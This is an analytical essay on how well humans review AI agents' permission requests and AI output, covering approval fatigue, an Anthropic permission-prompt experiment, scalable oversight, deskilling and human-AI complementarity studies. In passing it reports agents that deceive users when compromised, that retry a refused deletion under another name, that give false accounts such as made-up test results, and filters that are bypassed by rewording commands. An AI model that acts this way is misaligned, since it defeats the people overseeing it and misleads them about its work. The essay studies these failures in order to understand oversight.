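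A reviewer gets less information from an agent's permission prompt than the students got from the gauges. The agent has already chosen the action, and the user sees the request before forming a view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it before making their own. It also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

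People do especially badly when the agent is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants simulated tasks in areas such as healthcare, software development and human resources, in which an attacker had taken control of the agent. Only 8.6% perceived the deception, and experts were more susceptible than others in some scenarios. Detecting this kind of deception is different from judging a visibly dangerous command, because a compromised agent can shape the information a person uses to make the judgment.

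Reviewers can also miss problems when they don't blindly trust the system. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 participants as they oversaw coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success in finding defects varied widely. So neither visible effort nor confidence is a reliable sign that a reviewer has caught the problem.

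### Does making many decisions wear people out?

The term "approval fatigue" suggests that people run out of mental energy. In their study of file losses, Zhong and colleagues attribute users' decision to switch off prompts to "decision fatigue", a proposed effect in which making many decisions makes later ones worse. Psychologists disagree about how well the evidence supports it. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025), published in *Communications Psychology*, examined medical judgements by staff at a national telephone advice service and did not find the predicted deterioration.

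That result does not rule out approval fatigue. Callers to a medical service have different problems, and staff must ask questions before they can decide anything, while an approval prompt looks like the last one and takes one click. Habituation, rarity and trust in the agent could all lower scrutiny during a session even if the reviewer's mental energy is not depleted. This matters because a break might restore a tired reviewer but would not make dangerous requests any less rare.

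Reviewers in one study approved a larger share of AI agents' code changes as they reviewed more of them, but the cause is unclear. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in public projects between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews, it rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the latest tenth.

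Yu and colleagues found no decline in four measures of how varied, specific and constructive these reviewers' comments were, and the average length stayed at about 17 or 18 words. The comments should have become shorter or vaguer if the reviewers had stopped reading. Approvals may have risen because the agents improved over the seven months, or because reviewers learned which changes were safe. Yu and colleagues did not measure how many faults reviewers missed, so the rise in approvals does not establish that reviewers caught a smaller share of faults.

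Users' accounts are mixed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful. Respondents also said that their scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action, so some may have become less careful only about requests that need little care. Wu and colleagues, who surveyed developers about supervising agents, hypothesize that people review requests less closely as the number grows, but leave testing this to future work.

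Showing a reviewer more requests can reduce safety if fatigue is strong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. It argues that the reviewer reads the five carefully but rubber-stamps a malicious action that arrives as the three-hundredth request. Whether the selective guard is safer also depends on how many harmful actions it fails to escalate. For example, if its reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions she sees, and an overloaded reviewer shown every action catches 30%, the selective guard must escalate more than three in eight harmful actions to stop more of them than the guard that asks about everything.

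### What did Anthropic's experiment find?

The August 2026 experiment tested permission prompts directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use its coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

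The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, a model that reads an agent's proposed actions and decides whether to block them. The check blocked 937, or 89%. According to the post, it blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

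| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the tester or the check rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of the ones it missed. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to catch too, and these testers would have been a poor backup for it.

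Anthropic also reports that testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

The drop from 17% to 5%, which looks like approval fatigue, explains only a small part of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who met the dangerous command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and about 874 would still have got through. Testers may have missed the command even early on because they brought habits from their own work, expected every prompt to be harmless, trusted the agent, or did not understand the commands. The experiment had no conditions that would separate these explanations.

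### How far do these results apply to real users?

With 1,053 testers, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%, so sampling error is not a serious concern. The doubts are about how the experiment compares with ordinary work.

Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at risk. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe an earlier banking experiment in which increasingly alarming clues suggested it was unsafe to continue. Two-thirds of the participants playing a role ignored all of the clues, compared with one-third of those using their own passwords. The testers were more like the role-players, so users may well catch more when the files are theirs. Users would also know things that no tester could, such as which branch holds a colleague's unfinished work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

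The testers' expertise is also unclear. The post calls them "paid professional testers", while a chart caption quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog (2026) calls them "paid developers". The post does not describe their programming experience. A tester who doesn't know what a command does can read it carefully and still approve it.

The post also gives no false alarm rates from the experiment, either for the testers or for the automatic check. Without knowing how often testers refused routine prompts, nobody can tell how many of their 143 refusals came from recognising the danger. If they refused 3% of prompts regardless of content, they would have stopped about 32 of the 1,053 dangerous commands by chance. An earlier post gives a false alarm rate of 0.4% for the automatic check, but on different commands.

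Another problem with comparing early and late prompts is that the post does not say whether the company randomly assigned how many prompts came before the dangerous one. Testers who clicked quickly without reading would have got through more prompts in the same time, so they would have been more likely to reach 50 before the swap. The late group would then have a lower catch rate even if nobody's attention had declined. Random assignment would prevent this by spreading quick and careful testers evenly across early and late positions.

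Anthropic published the results in the post announcing the automatic check as the default setting, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. It also decided which commands counted as "clearly dangerous", and the post does not list them. A catch rate of 13.6% is not implausible, but the size of the gap between people and the check could depend heavily on which commands were chosen. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls it "arguably a regression" to replace careful human approval of every action with the automatic check.

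As of October 2026, there does not seem to be an independent replication. Willison accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not behave safely, and points out that the check still let 11% of the commands through. He also calls for independent confirmation, but of the company's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

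The closest independent evidence comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which compared approval with rules written in advance. In the study, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, a false alarm rate of about 6%. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

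This catch rate is more than four times the one in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Here, 39% of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's participants saw one dangerous command in a whole session of prompts. The prompts here also described each action in plain language (for example, posting publicly that the user was travelling), and 18 decisions gave participants little time to start approving out of habit.

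Some approvals in the overreach study may also have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The call was not part of the task, but many travellers would welcome it. Participants blocked about 68% of the other overreaching actions.

Another group in the study saw only ten prompts, including all seven overreach actions, because a model had approved the other eight actions automatically. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach actions, no better than the first group, so fewer prompts and a higher base rate may not always sharpen attention. People may have needed the routine actions as a comparison, or assumed that the model had already filtered out anything serious. With about 40 people in each group, the difference may also be due to chance.

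### Does a 97% approval rate mean that nobody is reading?

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. The company acknowledges that most are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving by reflex.

The approval rate doesn't show whether users notice dangerous requests, just as it didn't for the two invented reviewers who both approved 95% of requests. It would be good evidence of inattention only if well over 3% of the prompts were harmful, because users would then have to be approving many harmful ones. The company has not published the share of prompts that are harmful.

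Anthropic's best argument is a comparison with plan approvals, where users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This shows that users of the same product do object to some requests, but they can reject a plan for many reasons, such as wanting a different design or remembering something they forgot to ask for. A command to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with. That difference must explain part of the gap between 39% and 3%, and the figures do not show how much of the gap is due to inattention.

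The approval rate in the earlier Anthropic post was 93%, so the rise to 97% means refusals fell by more than half, from seven in 100 to three. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer unwanted actions. The mix of users who still see prompts may also have changed as people wrote allow-rules or switched the prompts off. In the posts, Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

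People can also shift their attention from approving each action to watching the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's usage data as suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the agent's progress and stops it when it goes wrong is supervising it, even if her approval rate is close to 100%. This works only for mistakes that unfold slowly enough for her to intervene, and a deletion happens too quickly.

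### How do misses accumulate?

Even a very good catch rate leaves a substantial risk over many harmful actions. If a reviewer catches each one independently with probability *c*, she catches all of *n* harmful actions with probability *c*ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − *c*ⁿ

| Catch rate | 1 harmful action | 5 harmful actions | 10 harmful actions | 50 harmful actions |
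|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests will more likely than not miss at least one if she reviews ten. To keep the chance of missing any of the ten below 5%, she would need to catch about 99.5% of dangerous requests.

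Here *n* counts only harmful actions, so the risk depends on the base rate and the workload. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and an agent sends 60 an hour, it sends ten harmful requests in about 21 eight-hour days. Ten such agents send that many in about two days. An organisation that adds agents therefore reaches the same cumulative risk sooner, even if its reviewers perform as well as before.

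In practice, a reviewer's catches are unlikely to be independent. Suppose she catches every harmful request on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, when she is distracted. Her average catch rate is 90%. If ten harmful requests arrive on a single day, there is a 10% chance that she misses all ten, and otherwise she misses none. A reviewer with the same catch rate whose catches were independent would have a 65% chance of missing at least one. Both would miss one request on average, but the first reviewer is more dangerous for an organisation that can survive an occasional error but not a run of them.

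An agent can also increase *n* by trying again. If the programmer refuses the command to delete a branch, the agent may propose a script that does the same thing under a different name. If she catches each attempt 90% of the time, five attempts have a 41% chance of getting the branch deleted. The chance is higher if the later versions are harder to recognise. A programmer who cannot tell what the script does may approve it no matter how closely she reads the prompt.

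## What must a reviewer know to judge an AI's work?

A reviewer can read a request carefully and still misjudge it. The request may leave out important information, such as the contents of a script it names. Or the reviewer may lack the knowledge to judge the request even when nothing is missing. A programmer who has never managed a database could read every line of a script that alters one and not realize that it will erase last year's orders. A database engineer might notice immediately, but only if the request includes the script.

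### What does a request to run a setup script leave out?

A request to run a setup script, such as "python3 setup.py", does not show what is in the file. Suppose one version of the script installs a piece of software, and another installs the same software but also sends the programmer's passwords to a stranger. The request is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees nothing else cannot tell them apart. However careful she is, she will on average refuse the harmful version at the same rate as the harmless one.

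She can open the file before she answers, but the script may load code that somebody else wrote, and the agent may have just edited the file itself. Zhong and colleagues describe a harder hypothetical case, in which an agent runs "cargo build", a routine command that assembles a program from its parts. One of those parts is a malicious outside package with a script that changes the user's command-line settings and reads her SSH key, a file that works like a password for other computers. To discover this before approving the command, she would have to inspect the outside packages as well as her own code.

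Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their 290 reports. Some prompts were too short to reveal anything, like the one for the setup script, and others were too complicated to interpret. In one complicated example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt shows a single line of code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and then searches the file for both words.

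The study may have undercounted such cases, because a user who approved a harmful command without understanding it may never connect the damage to that command.

Automatic filters have the same weakness when they check only the command. For example, a filter may block the usual delete command but allow a short Python program that deletes the same file. Zhong and colleagues found such filters in 52 of the reports.

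The user can't rely on the agent to tell her about harm afterwards either. In 68% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results.

A better approach is to show the reviewer what a command does. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. If a malicious script added a stranger's login key and deleted a log, the user would see both changes before accepting them. Agents that could inspect the effects of their own commands undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so a user would still have to recognise them as unwanted. Holding changes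 back can't reverse a leak, so the system asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files.

But more information is not always better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) call it a critical challenge to design records of an agent's steps that inform people without overwhelming them. A longer record takes more time to read and exposes more private content to the reviewer.

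Even a prompt that states an action's effect exactly may not give a reviewer enough information to judge it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of an agent that proposes to delete all the .tmp files in a project. Such files are usually disposable, but whether deleting them is safe depends on how the team works. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply such information if the user never stated it.

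### What do practitioners check before they approve?

People who use agents at work seem to fill these gaps with rules of thumb. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 67.3% were less willing to approve requests that did not fit the task.

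These rules are sensible, but users can apply them only if the prompt shows what kind of action they are approving. A request to run a setup script fits almost any programming task and doesn't show whether the script will read, write or delete anything. Even read-only access can be harmful, since an agent that reads a password can leak it. Although 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant access to sensitive data, a user who would refuse a request to read her SSH key may still approve a build command that reads it.

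Practitioners may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. When interviewees answered in their own words, almost half described partial understanding or none. One reported understanding only the output and "observable things". Another had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

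The agent's account of its reasoning could help, but 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped it or read less of it because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. All these figures are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not necessarily review their agents' actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 of 202 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or accessing the internet, without close review. Of the other developers, 67% said the same. This difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

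Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing code and approving actions require different things of a reviewer. A code reviewer can see exactly which lines have changed and return to them later, while someone approving an action has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This could mean that people look more closely when they have something concrete to examine, or simply that careful people check both code and actions.

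Knowing about the dangers in general doesn't seem to be enough. A developer can know that agents sometimes leak passwords and still be unable to tell which command will leak them. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't establish that awareness makes people careless, because the survey can't show which came first, and approving a familiar action quickly may be reasonable.

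### Can effort make up for missing expertise?

Even when a request shows everything, the reviewer has to understand it. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A capable reviewer with enough time and an internet connection might be able to work out what she doesn't know.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing doctorates. Other experts with the same background in the same field got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight. Highly skilled people with expertise in other fields got only 34% right, even though they could use the web freely and spent over half an hour on each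 question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

The gap would be smaller on most questions that arise in ordinary work. The researchers wanted questions that a web search could not easily answer, and they paid the writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. GPQA therefore shows that intelligence, effort and a search engine help little on some questions, but not how common those questions are.

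GPT-4 scored at most 39% in the researchers' 2023 tests, far below the experts. AI systems have since overtaken them. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model scored about 78% on the "Diamond" subset of the questions, compared with about 70% for experts it had recruited. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. These are the developers' own results, and scores on the subset are not directly comparable with those on the full set. But on questions like these, a non-expert reviewer would now be checking a system that answers far more accurately than she can, and even an expert would often do worse than the system.

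The GPQA results alone don't rule out that non-experts could be good reviewers, because reviewing an answer is different from answering a question. A reviewer can check a proposed answer step by step, and may spot a contradiction in an argument she couldn't have written.

### Does research help people find a model's mistakes?

Scalable oversight is research on how weaker judges, such as people, can check the work of stronger AI systems. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge a model's answers in fields where most had no expertise. Each received 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

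For each question, participants went through the same steps:

1. They stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they research to check its answer.

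The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%. Participants with the aid finished with 73% right and those without it with 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants seem to have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's answer. One participant who could not settle a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

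A search that finds nothing wrong is worth much less when a non-expert carries it out. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right. A reviewer looks for evidence against it, and finds some with probability *d* if the answer is wrong and never if it is right. If she finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − *d*))

Suppose there is a 75% chance that a piece of AI work contains no error. If an expert who would find nine errors in ten checks it and finds none, that chance rises to 97%. If a non-expert who would find one in ten checks it and finds none, it rises only to 77%. Both can truthfully report that they searched and found no problem, so a manager reading their reports would not see the difference. The non-expert may not see it either, because she would need to know the subject to estimate how much she is missing.

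The calculation also shows that growing confidence in a wrong answer does not prove bias, because even an unbiased reviewer should become slightly more confident when an honest search finds nothing wrong with it. Every participant saw the model's answer before doing any research, so there was no comparison group to show what people would have concluded without it. Participants' written explanations are better evidence of bias, though they are selected examples. Participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

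The poor quality of the aid may explain why it didn't help. Recchia and colleagues showed experts the 12 questions the model got wrong and the research it had suggested. On average, the experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A non-expert could not easily tell which suggestions those were.

Hearing both sides may help people resist a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes an earlier experiment with 192 people. Each answered four questions of the same kind after chatting with GPT-3.5, and half first read a model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's preferred answer, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. But the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy,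 which was 73% with them and 69% without them, both below the model's 75%.

These results contrast with an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Conversations that ended in a right answer were also shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Participants probably answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This raises the score without anybody finding a flaw in the model's reasoning, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations and more mistakes, so conversation length is only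 weak evidence for this explanation.

These findings apply to people without expertise who had limited time, simple aids and older models. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts might show less bias, and that the results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods, such as multi-round debates between two models.

### Why do fluent errors get past non-experts?

People who cannot judge the substance of an answer tend to judge its surface, such as clear writing, a confident tone and references to sources. These signs are somewhat informative when a person wrote the answer, because someone who doesn't understand contract law will usually struggle to write a polished paragraph about it. A language model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong, so reviewers can't use polish to tell its good answers from its bad ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies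 in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

Suppose an agent writes a function to sort customers by the date of their last order. The code is tidy, runs without errors and has a clear comment. But the dates are stored as text, with the day first, and the function sorts them alphabetically, so it puts 2 December 2025 ("02/12/2025") before 3 January 2025 ("03/01/2025"). The test still passes if every date in the test data falls in the same month. A programmer who has made this mistake herself will look for it, but other reviewers may see only a clear comment and a list that looks right.

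In the signal detection model, expertise widens the gap between the average impressions that sound and faulty work make on a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of sound work. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, she catches 64% of faulty work. If they are one standard deviation apart, she catches 26%, and if they are identical, she catches 5%, no better than rejecting work at random. A non-expert who compensates by being stricter may also "correct" right answers.

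Experienced developers have trouble with this too. When Wu and colleagues asked about reviewing code written by agents, 51% of the 201 respondents said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Expertise in one area can also give people false confidence in a neighbouring one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* mentions experienced developers who rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language that is new to them. They know how programs work in general, but not which mistakes are easy to make in that language.

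### Do people lose their expertise when they mainly supervise?

An organisation may start with expert reviewers and still end up without them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where automatic controls did most of the work that operators had once done. The operators now watched the controls and took over when something went wrong.

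Bainbridge pointed out that people keep a skill by using it, so experts who only monitor a process gradually become less skilled at operating it. Yet they have to take over when the process behaves abnormally, which requires more skill than routine operation. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had that practice. More reliable automation makes this worse because it fails less often, which gives operators fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

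Some of the most direct evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. They compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

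| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth in relative terms. All 19 doctors were experienced. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

This does not establish that AI caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after, and studied only three months of each in one country. The patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have changed with the season or over time for some other reason. The review calls the result an early signal, and its search found no other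 direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to the system directing their attention and looked less actively without it. Patients' adenomas go unnoticed either way, but the distinction matters for the remedy, since a reminder or a short period of work without AI might restore a doctor's habits but not a lost skill.

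*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and doubt their first impression, all of which reviewers must do. Beginners are worse off than experts because they may never acquire the knowledge. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If reviewers approve work they no longer understand, their approvals may teach the next model that such work is acceptable.

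This position paper draws mostly on studies of people who used AI to do a task, not on studies that tracked the same reviewers' catch rates over several years. Its conclusion is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how fast reviewers of agents lose their ability, or whether reviewing itself gives them enough practice to keep it. A programmer who reads code critically every day uses more of her knowledge than a plant operator who watches a dial, but a programmer who mostly clicks "approve" is much more like the operator.

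The paper recommends that organisations rotate reviewers and preserve their knowledge of the field, and that developers design agents to make people stop and think at important moments. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. An organisation that wanted all its reviewers to do this would have to give them time for work an agent could do faster, and so lose part of the saving that led it to use agents.

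## How can a reviewer make good AI output worse?

A reviewer can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose an agent writes a function to sort customers by the date of their last order, and correctly converts the dates from text before sorting them. A reviewer who doesn't see why the conversion is needed may remove it to simplify the code, and the list will come out in the wrong order. Review raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as AI systems improve, because more of the answers are already right.

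### When does review lower accuracy?

Suppose that the AI system is right with probability *a*, and that the reviewer spoils a share *f* of its right answers and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones. The final answer is right if the system was right and she left its answer alone, or if the system was wrong and she repaired it. The accuracy after review is therefore

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

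Here *f* is the reviewer's false alarm rate, if every change she makes to a right answer makes it wrong. Her repair rate *r* can be well below her catch rate, because she may notice an error without knowing the right answer. For example, she might see that a clause in a contract is mistranslated and replace it with another mistranslation.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if she spoils 10% of right answers and repairs 40% of wrong ones.

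| Accuracy of the AI alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 50 | 65% |
| 70% | 120 | 70 | 75% |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 20 | 95 | 87.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 99 | 89.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but she raises the accuracy of a system that is right 70% of the time and lowers the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time. She raises accuracy only if *a* is below *r* / (*r* + *f*), which is 80% for her. To avoid making the 95% system less accurate, she could spoil at most about 2% of its right answers.

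Review also makes improvements in the system harder to see. The formula can be rewritten as *r* + *a* × (1 − *f* − *r*), which for this reviewer is 0.4 + 0.5*a*. If the system becomes ten percentage points more accurate, the reviewed output improves by only five, and even with a perfect system it would be only 90% accurate.

This assumes that *f* and *r* stay the same as the system improves, which they may not. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so *r* may fall. But a reviewer who learns that the system is usually right may overrule it less often, which lowers *f*.

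Reviewers do adjust in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a hospital system that introduced an AI program to detect blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the program was reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it. The study measured agreement with the program, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the radiologists were rejecting fewer correct findings or fewer incorrect ones.

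### Do people and AI do better together on average?

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than whether AI helps people. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool for its doctors can compare their performance with and without it. But if an organisation already uses an AI system for the task and is deciding whether to add a reviewer, it has to compare the reviewed output with the system's unreviewed output.

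Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

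The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.64, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

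The last row is the most relevant to reviewing a strong AI system. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with using the AI's output unchanged.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that produced both results. The participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

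| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they overrode any of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits both results.

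The average does not predict what will happen in a particular workplace, because results varied greatly between experiments. An organisation may not know in advance whether its people or its AI system will do better. The researchers used the better of two measured averages as the baseline, so chance errors will have made it look slightly too good.

About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone (*g* of 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant.

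The experiments were also published between January 2020 and June 2023, and mostly tested older kinds of AI than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They found 420 eligible papers, but only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. In these, combinations of humans and AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

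AI agents searched for and screened the studies in this update and extracted their data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and acknowledge that the agents may have missed studies or misread experimental designs. The update also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its experiments probably used models less capable than current ones. Still, a loss appeared in two largely separate sets of experiments on different kinds of AI.

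### How much can people add to a stronger model?

People could still help a stronger model if they were right where it was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for such cases in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using questions about specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. They recruited over 420 members of the public online, collected three to five answers to each question, and compared the majority answer with the answer from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

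On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, the participants' majority answer 49.9%, and individual participants 43.5% on average. The best combination scored 69.3%, but participants answered without seeing the model's answers, so they were not reviewing them. A rule then picked either the model's answer or the participants', based on how confident each was. The gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

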